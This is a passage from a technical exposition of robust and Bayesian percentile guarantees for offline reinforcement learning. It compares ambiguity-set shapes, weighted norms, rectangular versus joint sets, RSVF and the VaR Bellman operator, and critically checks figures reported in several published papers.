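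The planner can set aside a small part of the log for choosing the weights, because they only need a rough estimate of the value function. Using 10% of the log this way would make the radius only about 5% larger. Splitting the log in half would make it 41% larger, which could cancel much of the benefit of better weights. If the planner instead bases the weights on expert knowledge or on an older log from a similar site, and fixes them before looking at the new data, the planner can use the whole new log for the radius.

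The planner can also choose a few weight vectors in advance and make the guarantee hold for all of them at once. With ten candidates, each set must fail with probability at most $\delta/10$. In the 50-state problem, this enlarges an unweighted Hoeffding radius by less than 3%, and the increase for weighted sets should be similarly small unless the weights are very uneven. The planner can then use the whole log to build all ten sets and report the highest robust return.

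## How much of the looseness comes from the shape of the set?

Two sets can contain the true model with the same probability and give very different guarantees. The worst case depends on how far a set extends towards models with low returns, so a set can be large in other directions without weakening the guarantee.

### The span bound

For a given state and action, let $z_{s,a}=r_{s,a}+\gamma\hat v$ be the vector of values that the robust planner attaches to the possible next states. The span of the set is the largest difference in expected value between two of its members:

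$$\beta_{s,a}=\max_{p,\,q\,\in\,\mathcal P_{s,a}}(p-q)^{\mathsf T}z_{s,a}$$

Behzadian and colleagues proved that if a rectangular set contains the true model with probability $1-\delta$, and $\delta<1/2$, then the gap between the best percentile guarantee $y^\star$ and the robust return satisfies

$$0\le y^\star-\hat\rho\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}\beta_{s,a}$$

The left-hand inequality is the coverage theorem. For the right-hand one, suppose the set contains $P^\star$, and let $\beta$ be the largest span. The robust value $\hat v(s)$ is at least the worst-case value of every action in state $s$. The true expected value of an action exceeds its worst case by at most $\beta$, so it exceeds $\hat v(s)$ by at most $\beta$. Let $m$ be the largest amount by which the best values under $P^\star$ exceed the robust ones. One step contributes at most $\beta$ to this excess, and later steps contribute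 at most $\gamma m$. Therefore $m\le\beta+\gamma m$, so $m\le\beta/(1-\gamma)$.

So with probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy has a true return above $\hat\rho+\beta/(1-\gamma)$. If $y^\star$ were above this limit, the best percentile policy's true return would exceed the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is impossible, because the two events exclude each other and so can't both have probability above one half.

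The bound is often too loose to be useful as a number. In the pump example with credible regions, lubricant C has the largest span. Its weekly survival probability ranges from about 0.37 to 0.97, and a running pump has a robust value of 2.02, so the span is about $0.9\times0.60\times2.02\approx1.1$. The bound on the gap is then about 11, although no return can exceed 10. The actual gap is 0.32, the difference between 2.34 and 2.02.

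The bound is loose for three reasons. The proof uses the largest span at every step, includes actions that a good policy would never take, and compares the robust policy with one chosen by someone who knows $P^\star$. The result is more useful as a guide to design than as a numerical bound, because it shows which feature of the set a planner should try to reduce.

### Four sets with the same coverage

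The earlier example with three outcomes worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1 is small enough to calculate exactly. It has a Dirichlet posterior with parameters (10, 10, 1) and a confidence level of 80%. The expected reward depends only on the probability of the bad outcome, $p_3$, and has a VaR of 0.153.

The set of all distributions with $p_3\le0.077$ contains exactly 80% of the posterior probability, and its worst case equals the VaR, so no valid bound can be higher.

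An ordinary L1 ball does much worse. The posterior mean is (0.476, 0.476, 0.048), and the first two probabilities have standard deviations of about 0.106 each, compared with 0.045 for $p_3$. The ball needs a radius of about 0.31 to hold 80% of the posterior, mostly because the split between the first two outcomes is so uncertain. But a ball that large also allows $p_3$ to rise by 0.155, which lowers the guarantee to about zero.

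The table compares four sets, each sized to contain 80% of the posterior probability. The two weighted sets limit $\sum_i w_i\lvert p_i-\bar p_i\rvert$ instead of the unweighted sum.

| Set | Highest $p_3$ in the set | Span | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L1 ball | 0.203 | 0.25 | −0.003 |
| L1 with weights (0.25, 0.25, 1) | 0.134 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| L1 with weights (0, 0, 1) | 0.092 | 0.11 | 0.135 |
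| All distributions with $p_3\le0.077$ | 0.077 | 0.10 | 0.153 |

The best set in the table, $p_3\le0.077$, takes up about 15% of the triangle of possible distributions, while the worst, the ordinary ball, takes up about 10%. The smallest set with 80% coverage therefore does not necessarily give the tightest guarantee.

The third set's lower bound falls short of the VaR because the set is symmetric. It excludes distributions in which the bad outcome is unusually rare. Excluding them does not raise the lower bound, but it reduces coverage, so the set must include higher values of $p_3$ to compensate.

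The second row uses the weights that Behzadian and colleagues chose for this example. They report a guarantee of 0.16, twice the value in the table. At the size they report, the set does hold about 79% of the posterior, but its worst case is 0.08. Sampling error could explain the small excess over the VaR, but not a factor of two. The example still supports their point, because even the correct figure is well above the ordinary ball's guarantee.

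### Choosing the weights

In a larger problem, the planner has to find a good shape automatically. Behzadian and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Solve the MDP with the posterior mean as the transition model, which gives a rough value function and so a rough $z$ for each state and action.
2. Find the radii that ordinary, unweighted sets would need.
3. At those radii, choose the weights that make the span small.
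4. Discard the radii and compute new ones from posterior draws, so that the weighted sets hold the required probability.

The third step relies on a simple upper bound. Two distributions $p$ and $q$ both sum to 1, so subtracting a constant $\lambda$ from every entry of $z$ doesn't change $(p-q)^{\mathsf T}z$. For a weighted L1 set of radius $\psi$, this gives

$$\beta\le2\psi\,\max_i\frac{\lvert z_i-\lambda\rvert}{w_i}$$

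Multiplying all the weights and the radius by the same number leaves the set unchanged, so the procedure fixes the scale by requiring $\sum_i w_i^2=1$. To lower the largest ratio, the planner then has to raise the weight of the state with that ratio and lower other weights. The largest ratio is as small as possible when all the ratios are equal, which happens when $w_i$ is proportional to $\lvert z_i-\lambda\rvert$. States with extreme values therefore get large weights, so the set allows little error in their probabilities.

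A weighted L∞ set limits each error separately, requiring $w_i\lvert p_i-\bar p_i\rvert\le\psi$ for every next state. The bound then uses the sum of the ratios instead of their maximum, and the best weights are proportional to the cube root of $\lvert z_i-\lambda\rvert$. The 2021 algorithm lists the two formulas under the opposite norms because its label refers to the norm in the upper bound, not the norm that defines the set. Russel and colleagues label them correctly in the 2019 paper. For both norms, the calculation takes time proportional to the number of states.

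The fourth step is essential because the requirement $\sum_i w_i^2=1$ is only a proxy for coverage, and changing the set's shape at a fixed radius can leave a large part of the posterior outside it. Without this step, the guarantees would look strong but have no stated confidence level.

The procedure also needs a value for $\lambda$. For L1 sets, the recommended choice is halfway between the highest and lowest values, because this makes the bound tightest when the weights are equal. In the three-outcome example, the halfway point is −0.375, which is 0.625 from all three values. The recommended weights are then equal, so the procedure returns the ordinary ball, with its guarantee of about zero. The weights in the second row of the table come from $\lambda=0$, and the weights in the third row come from the median value, $\lambda=0.25$.

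Behzadian and colleagues found no significant benefit from optimising $\lambda$ in preliminary experiments, but here it raises the guarantee from −0.003 to 0.135. A Bayesian planner can safely try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the highest guarantee.

### Weighted sets without a prior

Without a posterior to sample from, the planner needs a concentration inequality for the weighted distance. For L∞ sets, Behzadian and colleagues prove that

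$$\Pr\Big[\max_i w_i\lvert\bar p_i-p^\star_i\rvert\ge\psi\Big]\le2\sum_{i=1}^{S}\exp\Big(-\frac{2\psi^2n}{w_i^2}\Big)$$

This bound follows from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each next state and then taking a union bound over the states. As with the weighted L1 bound, the right-hand side times $SA$ must be at most $\delta$, and the published theorem has that inequality reversed.

The L∞ set avoids the factor of $2^S$ because it limits the error on each next state separately, rather than on groups of states. With 50 states, 5 actions and 100 transitions per pair, equal weights of 1 give a margin of 0.256 for each next state. If one next state is very bad and all the others are equally good, the worst case in the L∞ set moves 0.256 of the probability to the bad state. The L1 set, with its radius of 0.93, would move 0.465. But with two very bad states, the L∞ set allows up to 0.512 in total,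 so the L1 set is tighter. Russel and colleagues similarly expect L∞ sets to do well when only a few next states have unusual values.

How much do weights help in this setting? For L1 sets, the bound rules out any gain over the standard radius. Let $w_1$ be the largest weight. The first term of the weighted L1 inequality is

$$2^S\exp\Big(-\frac{\psi^2n}{2w_1^2}\Big)$$

This term alone must be at most $\delta/(SA)$, which requires $\psi/w_1$ to be at least the standard L1 radius. Any distribution within the standard radius of the observed frequencies has a weighted distance of at most $w_1$ times its ordinary distance. That is at most $\psi$, so the distribution belongs to the weighted set. The weighted set therefore contains the ordinary set, and its worst case is at least as bad. A planner who sets aside part of the log to choose weights for this bound has less data left and doesn't get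 a better guarantee.

Good weights can help slightly with L∞ sets. In the 50-state problem, they reduce the margin for the most important next state from 0.256 to 0.215 at best, but widen the margins elsewhere.

The difficulty comes from the inequality rather than from weighting itself. The union bound covers errors in every group of states and gives each group the same small share of the allowed failure probability, so the bound is no tighter when the set only needs to limit error in one direction. A sharper inequality might give a tighter bound in that case. Posterior sampling takes the set's shape into account automatically because it measures the weighted distance directly.

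### What the experiments measured

In 2021, Behzadian and colleagues tested the method on five standard problems at 95% confidence. They report the loss $(\bar\rho-\hat\rho)/\lvert\bar\rho\rvert$, where $\hat\rho$ is the guaranteed return and $\bar\rho$ is the return forecast under the posterior mean. A loss of 0 means the guarantee equals the forecast, which is generally unattainable because even the best percentile guarantee can be below the forecast.

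| Problem | Bayesian, ordinary L1 | Bayesian, weighted L1 | Frequentist, ordinary L1 | Frequentist, weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The weights cut the loss by a geometric mean factor of 2.8 in the Bayesian setup and 1.6 in the frequentist one, but the results vary widely between problems. For the inventory problem, the Bayesian guarantee rises from 3.6 to 15.0, but the forecast is 163, so the user still learns very little. Most of the frequentist improvement comes from machine replacement, and the factor for the other four problems is only about 1.1.

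The result for cart-pole, a task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, is also uncertain. For the weighted L1 set, the paper's appendix gives a guarantee of 8.25 and a forecast of 11.11, which imply a loss of 0.26, not 0.12. With the appendix's cart-pole figures for both sets, the average Bayesian factor is 2.3.

In a 2019 test on RiverSwim with 100 transitions per state-action pair, Russel and colleagues had also found that adding weights to the Bayesian L1 set raised its guaranteed return from 2,278 to 21,591.

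Some of the frequentist gains conflict with the inequality meant to justify them. In the 2021 RiverSwim test, the frequentist L1 guarantee rises from 12,555 to 29,472. On a poster for the 2019 work, Russel and colleagues show an increase from 9.14 to 45.09 for cart-pole with the Hoeffding L1 set. A weighted L1 set that satisfies the theorem can't improve on the standard set, so these gains must come from something else.

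Knowing which transitions are impossible may explain part of the improvement. In the 2021 method, the planner gives an impossible next state an infinite weight, which forces its probability to zero. In RiverSwim, an action leads at most to a neighbouring state, so this rule stops the worst case from sending the swimmer straight back to the start. If only the weighted sets used this information, part of the improvement, including in the Bayesian columns, would come from the information rather than the shape. A radius smaller than the theorem requires could also explain some of the improvement.

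The number of posterior draws raises a separate problem for the Bayesian columns. The appendix describes 20 recorded transitions for each pair and 20 draws from the posterior. The radius would then be the largest of 20 distances, and the expected coverage over 12 uncertain pairs would be about 56% instead of 95%. The radius would be the same at 50% confidence, yet the published guarantees are lower at 95% than at 50% in every problem. This suggests that the experiments used more draws than the appendix describes, or that they didn't divide $\delta$ by the number of pairs.

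The results are therefore stronger evidence that shape matters than that any individual guarantee holds. The tables also omit the policies' true returns and how often the guarantees were too high, so a reader can't separate the benefit of a better policy from that of a tighter bound.

Behzadian and colleagues also tried a more refined version of the third step, choosing the L1 weights by solving a second-order cone program that minimises a tighter upper bound on the span. The resulting guarantees were lower than those from the simple formula in all five problems, in both setups. A shape that looks better at a fixed radius may need a larger radius to restore coverage.

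### What rectangularity adds

Better weights improve the set for each state and action, but a rectangular set still combines the worst members of all these sets. If the errors are independent, they will almost never all be bad at once.

Suppose a repair crew visits 100 sites in turn and earns 1 for each successful repair. Each site has its own success probability, which is estimated at 0.8 from 64 earlier repairs there, with a standard error of 0.05. Without discounting, the forecast is 80 successful repairs. The errors at different sites are independent and largely cancel, so the standard error of the total is only $0.05\times\sqrt{100}=0.5$, and the 95% lower bound on the expected total is about 79.2.

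A rectangular set gives a much lower guarantee, even if the set for every site has the ideal one-sided shape. Each site's set may exclude the true success probability with probability at most 0.0005, so it must extend 3.29 standard errors below the estimate, to about 0.635. The worst case uses this value at all 100 sites, so the guarantee is 63.5. If the errors are independent, the probability that the true value is at least this far below the estimate at every site is around $10^{-330}$.

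The margin in the rectangular set grows in proportion to the number of sites, whereas the actual uncertainty grows with the square root of that number. Here the margin is 20 times larger than it needs to be. The union bound accounts for a factor of two because it raises the margin at each site from 1.645 to 3.29 standard errors. The other factor of ten comes from adding up errors that should partly cancel.

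A joint limit on the errors removes much of this excess. The set of all models whose squared errors, each measured in standard errors, add up to at most 124 is an ellipsoid that contains the true model with 95% probability. The total is lowest when the errors are spread over the 100 sites, about 1.1 standard errors each, which gives a guarantee of 74.4. This is still below 79.2 because the ellipsoid covers the true model in all directions, while this user needs a bound on only one total.

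Rectangularity doesn't always loosen the guarantee this much. In the pump problem, the robust policy uses a single uncertain state-action pair, so there are no errors to cancel. If all 100 sites shared one unknown success probability, the errors would all go in the same direction, and a rectangular set built from the shared estimate would add no looseness. Rectangularity adds the most looseness when a policy passes through many states whose probabilities the planner estimated from separate data.

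### One budget for the whole model

Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a non-rectangular set of this kind from one continuous sequence of states and actions, recorded while an operator followed a fixed but possibly unknown policy. They study the long-run average reward per step instead of the discounted return. Successive records are correlated because each transition starts where the last one ended.

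Their construction starts from large deviations theory, which describes how quickly the probability of a misleading log shrinks as the log grows. Take a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices, with true transition probabilities $P$. The probability that a log of $T$ transitions shows frequencies close to some other chain $\hat P$ falls roughly like $e^{-T\cdot D}$. The exponent, called the rate function, is

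$$D=\sum_x\hat\mu(x)\sum_y\hat P(x,y)\log\frac{\hat P(x,y)}{P(x,y)}$$

Here $\hat\mu(x)$ is the fraction of the log spent in state $x$. The inner sum is the relative entropy between the observed and candidate probabilities for that state, as in a likelihood region for a single pair. The outer sum combines the states. For the MDP, Li and colleagues use a similar function of the joint frequencies of state, action and next state. The uncertainty set contains every model for which this function is at most a chosen number $r$.

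All states share the same budget $r$, so a model that is very pessimistic about one state must stay close to the data in the others. In the repair example, the set is approximately the ellipsoid. Because errors are weighted by $\hat\mu(x)$, they use little of the budget in states that the log rarely visits, where the data give little information.

The planner usually wants to evaluate a different policy from the operator's, and that policy would visit the states with different frequencies. Li and colleagues therefore transform each distribution in the set into the one that the new policy would produce under the same transition model. Their estimate for the new policy is the lowest average reward given by any distribution in the transformed set.

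#### Which logs qualify

The theory for the Markov chain requires that the process can reach every state from every other. The pump that stays broken forever does not satisfy this, but a log in which the company repairs broken pumps could. To recover the whole transition model from the joint frequencies, the planner also needs the operator to keep using every action in every state, at least occasionally. Unlike some earlier work on Markov data, the theory does not assume that every transition is possible. The operator's policy and the transition model must stay the same throughout the log.

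#### In what sense the bound is least conservative

Li and colleagues prove that the probability of their estimate exceeding the true average reward decays exponentially at rate $r$ as the log grows. They also prove that their estimate is the least conservative of all those for which this probability decays at least as fast. The result extends from evaluating one policy to estimating the reward of the best one. It follows work by Van Parys and colleagues (2021), who showed that relative-entropy sets are optimal in the same sense for one-off decisions with independent data.

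This optimality is asymptotic and holds for a fixed $r$, so the set doesn't shrink as data accumulate. A longer log increases confidence in the bound, but the bound stays some distance below the true return. A user who wants 95% confidence would instead let $r$ shrink as the log grows, to tighten the bound.

The choice of $r$ then depends on factors that the asymptotic theory ignores. If we keep only the exponential term, 95% confidence with 10,000 transitions requires $e^{-rT}=0.05$, or $r=0.0003$. A crude finite-sample argument again treats each state-action pair as having its own list of next states drawn in advance. The probability of any particular table of counts is then at most $e^{-T\cdot D}$, with $D$ calculated for the transition probabilities alone, even though the records are correlated. With 6 states and 2 actions, a table has 72 entries, so there are at most $(T+1)^{72}$ tables.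 A union bound over all of them requires $r$ to be about 0.067, more than 200 times as large.

Both values are correct for their purpose, because a factor such as $(T+1)^{72}$ becomes negligible next to an exponential in the limit, but the factor still matters at 10,000 transitions. Li and colleagues also provide a finite-sample guarantee on the failure probability, but their claim that the set is least conservative applies only in the limit. The claim therefore doesn't settle which set gives the highest valid bound at 95% confidence with a log of realistic length.

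#### Computing the worst case

Because the set is not rectangular, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in general. Li and colleagues adapt an actor-critic algorithm, in which the critic searches for the worst model for the current policy, the actor adjusts the policy to do better against that model, and the two steps repeat. If the critic is accurate enough, the actor comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ iterations.

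The critic's task of finding the worst model in the set is the harder one. It uses projected Langevin dynamics, a search that moves downhill with added random noise so it can escape local minima, and that returns to the set whenever a step leaves it. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. Li and colleagues report that it still works well in their numerical experiments, and that the resulting estimates are competitive with leading methods on standard test problems from reinforcement learning and operations research.

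A search for the worst case that stops too soon gives a number above the robust value, so good average performance is weaker evidence for a guarantee than for an estimate. A rectangular set avoids this risk because value iteration reliably finds its worst case. But in a problem like the repair round, the rectangular set gives a guarantee of 63.5 instead of 74.4.

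## Can the bound hold if the set need not contain the true model?

In the Bayesian setting it can. The Bellman lemma asks only that the worst case be low enough at one vector, the robust policy's own value function $\hat v$. For every state $s$, with $a=\hat\pi(s)$ the action that the policy takes there, the lemma requires

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}p^{\mathsf T}\hat v\le(p^\star_{s,a})^{\mathsf T}\hat v$$

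A set can meet this requirement with high probability and still almost certainly leave out the true distribution. (The argument is Bayesian because the log fixes $\hat v$ and only $P^\star$ remains random.)

### One value function at a time

Let $\alpha$ be the permitted failure probability for a single state-action pair. If the pair's set contains $p^\star$ with probability $1-\alpha$, then

$$\Pr\Big[\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}p^{\mathsf T}v\le(p^\star_{s,a})^{\mathsf T}v\ \text{ for every } v\;\Big|\;D\Big]\ge1-\alpha$$

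For a closed convex set, the converse is also true, so this condition is equivalent to coverage. If $p^\star$ lies outside the set, a plane separates it from the set, and the inequality fails for a value function perpendicular to that plane.

The weaker requirement moves "for every $v$" outside the probability:

$$\Pr\Big[\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}p^{\mathsf T}v\le(p^\star_{s,a})^{\mathsf T}v\;\Big|\;D\Big]\ge1-\alpha\quad\text{for every } v$$

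Each value function may now fail under a different 5% of models, rather than all of them having to share the same 5%. This condition is still stronger than the lemma needs.

In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gupta (2015) showed how much smaller the change can make the ambiguity set. He studied a single decision that must satisfy a constraint under every distribution in the set. He proved that as data accumulate, there is a smallest convex set that meets the weaker requirement for all constraints that are concave in the unknown parameters. Any set that meets the stronger, frequentist requirement for those constraints must be larger in some directions, by a factor of order $\sqrt d$ for $d$ parameters.

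Concavity is essential to the result. Gupta showed that if the set must also work for even one particular convex quadratic constraint, it must be about as large as a confidence region. The expected next-step value $p^{\mathsf T}v$ is linear in $p$ and therefore concave. The return over many steps is generally neither convex nor concave in the transition probabilities, so a planner has to apply the result one step at a time and use the Bellman lemma to connect the steps.

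#### Where the square root comes from

Suppose the posterior for one pair is approximately Gaussian, with mean $\bar p$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Take as the ambiguity set an ellipsoid that extends $r$ standard deviations from the mean in every direction. Its worst expected value is

$$\bar p^{\mathsf T}v-r\sqrt{v^{\mathsf T}\Sigma v}$$

The square root is the posterior standard deviation of the expected value. For any fixed $v$, this worst case is below the true expected value with probability $1-\alpha$ if $r=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$, the standard normal quantile. This $r$ doesn't depend on the number of states, because $p^{\mathsf T}v$ is a single number.

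To contain the true distribution, the ellipsoid must allow for errors in all $S-1$ independent directions at once. The squared distance from the mean follows a chi-squared distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom, so the radius must be $\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,1-\alpha}}$.

| Next states | $\alpha$ | Radius for one $v$ at a time | Radius to contain $p^\star$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 3.08 | 1.9 |
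| 50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 8.14 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.33 | 3.64 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 3.09 | 9.24 | 3.0 |

Lobo and colleagues adapted Gupta's theorem to MDPs and proved that in large samples every credible region, whatever its shape, is at least this many times as wide as the smaller ellipsoid in some direction. The first two rows overstate what a planner would gain, because a guarantee for the whole model must divide $\delta$ among many states. The last two rows use $0.05/S$ for each state, which lowers the ratio for 50 states from 5 to 3.

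With 5 next states and $\alpha=0.05$, the smaller ellipsoid contains 39% of the posterior probability. With 50, it contains a fraction of about $10^{-22}$ and almost certainly excludes the true distribution. The worst case over this ellipsoid is still a valid bound with 95% probability for any value function that depends only on the logged data.

### RSVF: fitting the set to a few value functions

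A planner who knew $\hat v$ in advance could use the half-space of all distributions under which the expected value of $\hat v$ is at least the Value at Risk (VaR) of $(p^\star)^{\mathsf T}\hat v$. The worst case would then equal the VaR. But $\hat v$ comes from solving the robust MDP, so it depends on the set the planner is trying to build.

Petrik and Russell explain in the NeurIPS version of their paper that intersecting the half-spaces for all possible value functions usually fails to avoid the circularity, because VaR is not a concave function of $v$. For example, suppose three models are equally likely, each leading with certainty to a different next state, and the permitted failure probability is 40%. For the values (0, 1, 1), two of the three models give 1, so the VaR is 1 and the half-space contains only distributions that never reach the first state. The values (1, 0, 1) and (1,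 1, 0) rule out the second and third states in the same way, so the intersection is empty. In the Gaussian case, the intersection works and is the smaller ellipsoid described above.

Russel and Petrik proposed a way around this in 2018, called RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions). It protects against a short list of value functions and extends the list when necessary. For each pair and each $v$ on the list, define

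$$\mathcal K_{s,a}(v)=\{p:\ p^{\mathsf T}v\le g_{s,a}(v)\},\qquad g_{s,a}(v)=\mathrm{VaR}_{\delta/(SA)}\big[(p^\star_{s,a})^{\mathsf T}v\big]$$

This is the half-space on the pessimistic side. An ambiguity set's worst case is a valid bound for $v$ exactly when the set intersects this half-space. If it does, the set contains a distribution with an expected value of at most $g_{s,a}(v)$, the highest valid bound, so the worst case is valid too. Otherwise, the worst case is above $g_{s,a}(v)$ and is not a valid bound.

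The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Put an initial guess at the value function on the list.
2. For each state-action pair, find the smallest L1 ball that touches $\mathcal K_{s,a}(v)$ for every $v$ on the list. The centre is free to move, and a linear program finds both the centre and the radius.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls to get a policy $\hat\pi$ and its value function $\hat v$.
4. Check whether every ball touches $\mathcal K_{s,a}(\hat v)$. If so, stop and report the robust return. If not, add $\hat v$ to the list and go back to step 2.

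In the first round there is only one value function, so each ball shrinks to a single point and the robust MDP is an ordinary MDP with a pessimistic model. Any point in $\mathcal K_{s,a}(v)$ would satisfy the linear program, but the planner should choose one on the edge, because a point deeper inside lowers the guarantee without making it any safer.

#### A ball that excludes the best estimate

Petrik and Russell illustrate the method with the earlier posterior, a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (4, 3, 6), and the value functions $v_1=(0,0,1)$ and $v_2=(2,1,0)$. At 90% confidence for this one state-action pair, the highest valid bound is about 0.29 for $v_1$ and about 0.55 for $v_2$. The smallest ball that touches both half-spaces has a radius of only about 0.16 and can be centred on (0, 0.63, 0.37).

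The posterior mean, (0.31, 0.23, 0.46), is 0.8 from the ball's centre, which puts it far outside the ball. The ball contains less than 2% of the posterior, but its worst case is exactly right for both value functions. For other values it can be badly wrong. With the values (0, 1, 0), its worst case is 0.55, more than twice the expected value of 0.23 under the posterior mean. The algorithm therefore has to check the final $\hat v$ before it stops.

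#### Why the answer is safe when the algorithm stops

When the algorithm stops, each ball touches $\mathcal K_{s,a}(\hat v)$, so for each pair the inequality in the Bellman lemma fails with posterior probability at most $\delta/(SA)$. By the union bound, the inequality holds for all pairs at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the lemma then gives $\hat v\le v^{\hat\pi}$ in every state. The number of rounds doesn't affect the confidence, because every value function the algorithm tries is a function of the log and the final check concerns only the last one.

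The algorithm may never stop, because each change to the balls changes $\hat v$, which may then fail the check again. In the first 2019 version, Petrik and Russell suggest switching to ordinary credible regions for the pairs that fail. This switch also changes $\hat v$, so a pair that passed before may now fail, and the planner has to repeat the check. Switching every pair is always safe, because the sets then contain the true model with the required probability. According to the conference version, the implementation switches to credible regions after 100 rounds.

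The conference version is also more explicit about the theorem's limits. The theorem doesn't show that RSVF gives a better bound than the lowest possible reward divided by $1-\gamma$, which is always safe to report but useless. Petrik and Russell leave that comparison to experiments. They also state that the method doesn't work for frequentist guarantees.

#### How often the bounds were too high

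In Petrik and Russell's 2019 one-step test, RSVF's 95% bounds were too high in about 5% of datasets, while the sets designed to contain the true distribution gave no bounds that were too high. The value function is given in this test, so RSVF needs only one round. RSVF's bounds were tighter because it used all of the permitted failure rate.

In the full MDPs, RSVF lost its advantage in safety margin but kept some of its advantage in tightness. It was much closer than the credible regions to the true optimal return on RiverSwim, and also closer on the population problem. But every robust method, including RSVF, had a failure rate of 0% on both problems. With 100 datasets of each size on RiverSwim, an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, still below the permitted 5%. Petrik and Russell conclude that even RSVF is too conservative there and suggest moving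 beyond L1 balls and rectangular sets.

The main measure was the average distance between the guarantee and the true optimal return, which doesn't distinguish a tight bound from an invalid one. In the one-step test, the forecast under the posterior mean scored best on this measure even though it offered no meaningful safety.

### The VaR Bellman operator

Lobo and colleagues dispensed with building a set. Their operator replaces the worst case over a set with a posterior quantile of the one-step value:

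$$(\mathcal T_\alpha v)(s)=\max_a\ \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big[r_{s,a}+\gamma\,(p^\star_{s,a})^{\mathsf T}v\big]$$

This operator is a contraction, like the robust Bellman operator, so value iteration converges to a single $\hat v$. Adding a constant $c$ to every entry of $v$ raises the quantile by $\gamma c$, and raising some entries never lowers it. Two value vectors that differ by at most $c$ in every entry therefore give results that differ by at most $\gamma c$.

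#### Dividing the failure probability among states

For a policy that takes one action in each state, the Bellman lemma requires $S$ inequalities, one per state. Setting $\alpha=\delta/S$ makes them all hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, so with that confidence $\hat v$ is a lower bound on the policy's true values in every state. RSVF and the credible regions use $\delta/(SA)$ because their guarantees cover every action, including those the policy never takes.

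Lobo and colleagues state this result for every policy, but their definition includes randomised policies, for which the result can fail. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and each action is independently worth 1 with probability 0.96 and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha=0.05$ the VaR of each action is 1, so the operator assigns the policy a value of 1. But there is a 7.8% chance, above the allowed 5%, that at least one action is worth 0 and the policy is therefore worth less than 1. This gap in the proof doesn't matter in practice, because the maximum in the operator always selects a single action.

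For the pump log, only the running state is uncertain, so the full 5% failure probability can be allocated to it. The operator then selects lubricant A and guarantees 2.34, compared with 2.02 using the credible region. This matches the percentile criterion for a single lubricant. All of the improvement comes from not allocating failure probability to lubricants B and C. A better-shaped set could not help, because there are only two next states and the ball for A already reaches a survival probability of 1. A planner who also counted the broken state would allocate 2.5% to the running state and guarantee 2.12.

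#### The set behind the operator

Lobo and colleagues show that the operator is equivalent to a robust MDP with the ambiguity set

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\big\{p:\ p^{\mathsf T}\hat v\ge\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big[(p^\star_{s,a})^{\mathsf T}\hat v\big]\big\}$$

A planner that knew $\hat v$ from the start would have chosen this half-space. (If rewards depend on the next state, the definition should use reward plus discounted value instead of $\hat v$.) By the definition of VaR, the half-space contains at least $1-\alpha$ of the posterior for its pair.

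So the VaR operator in effect keeps coverage for the actions that the policy takes. It uses a credible region bounded only in the direction that affects the robust return, whereas the RSVF ball in the example above held less than 2% of the posterior. Both give the same bound if the ball just touches the pessimistic half-space, because the robust return depends only on a set's worst case at $\hat v$. Weighted L1 sets approach the same shape by stretching an ordinary ball in directions that do little to loosen the bound.

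#### Computing it

The planner draws $M$ models from the posterior and runs value iteration. At each step, it computes the one-step value of every state and action under all $M$ models, takes the $\alpha$-quantile of those values, and keeps the action with the highest quantile in each state. Each pass takes time proportional to $S^2AM$, and the method needs neither a linear program nor a radius.

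If the posterior is Gaussian, the planner can use the formula $\bar p^{\mathsf T}z-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\sqrt{z^{\mathsf T}\Sigma z}$ instead of sorting, where $z$ is reward plus discounted value. If the posterior is sub-Gaussian, with tails no heavier than some Gaussian's, replacing the normal quantile with $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}$ gives a valid lower bound at any sample size. At $\alpha=0.001$, this factor is 3.72, compared with 3.09 for the normal quantile. But $\Sigma$ must be the covariance of the Gaussian that bounds the tails, which can be wider than the posterior's own covariance if the posterior is a skewed Dirichlet.

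Small values of $\alpha$ require many draws, as with credible regions. With 50 states and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ is 0.001. For a Gaussian posterior, estimating the quantile at that level to a given accuracy takes about 20 times as many draws as estimating it at 0.05.

Lobo and colleagues also bound the distance from the best percentile guarantee $y^\star$. The bound has the same form as the earlier span bound, with the difference between a high and a low quantile in place of the span. In large samples it becomes

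$$\sqrt N\,(y^\star-\hat\rho)\le\frac{2\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta/S)\,\sigma_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation of a one-step value, scaled by $\sqrt N$. The number of states enters the normal quantile only through $\delta/S$. Going from 50 states to 5,000 raises that factor from 3.09 to 4.26.

### How good the policies were

In 2023, Lobo and colleagues tested the operator on RiverSwim with 5 states, an inventory problem with 30 states and 30 actions, and a pest population with 50 states and 5 actions. They built a Dirichlet posterior from simulated data, drew two sets of models from it, and used one to train the policies and the other to test them. A policy's score is the 5th percentile of its return across the test models. The two population columns differ in the number of posterior samples.

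| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, small | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR operator | 68.5 ± 5.1 | 458.0 ± 0.7 | −3,102 ± 430 | −4,577 ± 147 |
| VaR operator, Gaussian formula | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 452.8 ± 0.0 | −4,006 ± 9 | −4,570 ± 39 |
| Credible region, L1 | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 369.7 ± 0.0 | −5,615 ± 80 | −6,013 ± 1,178 |
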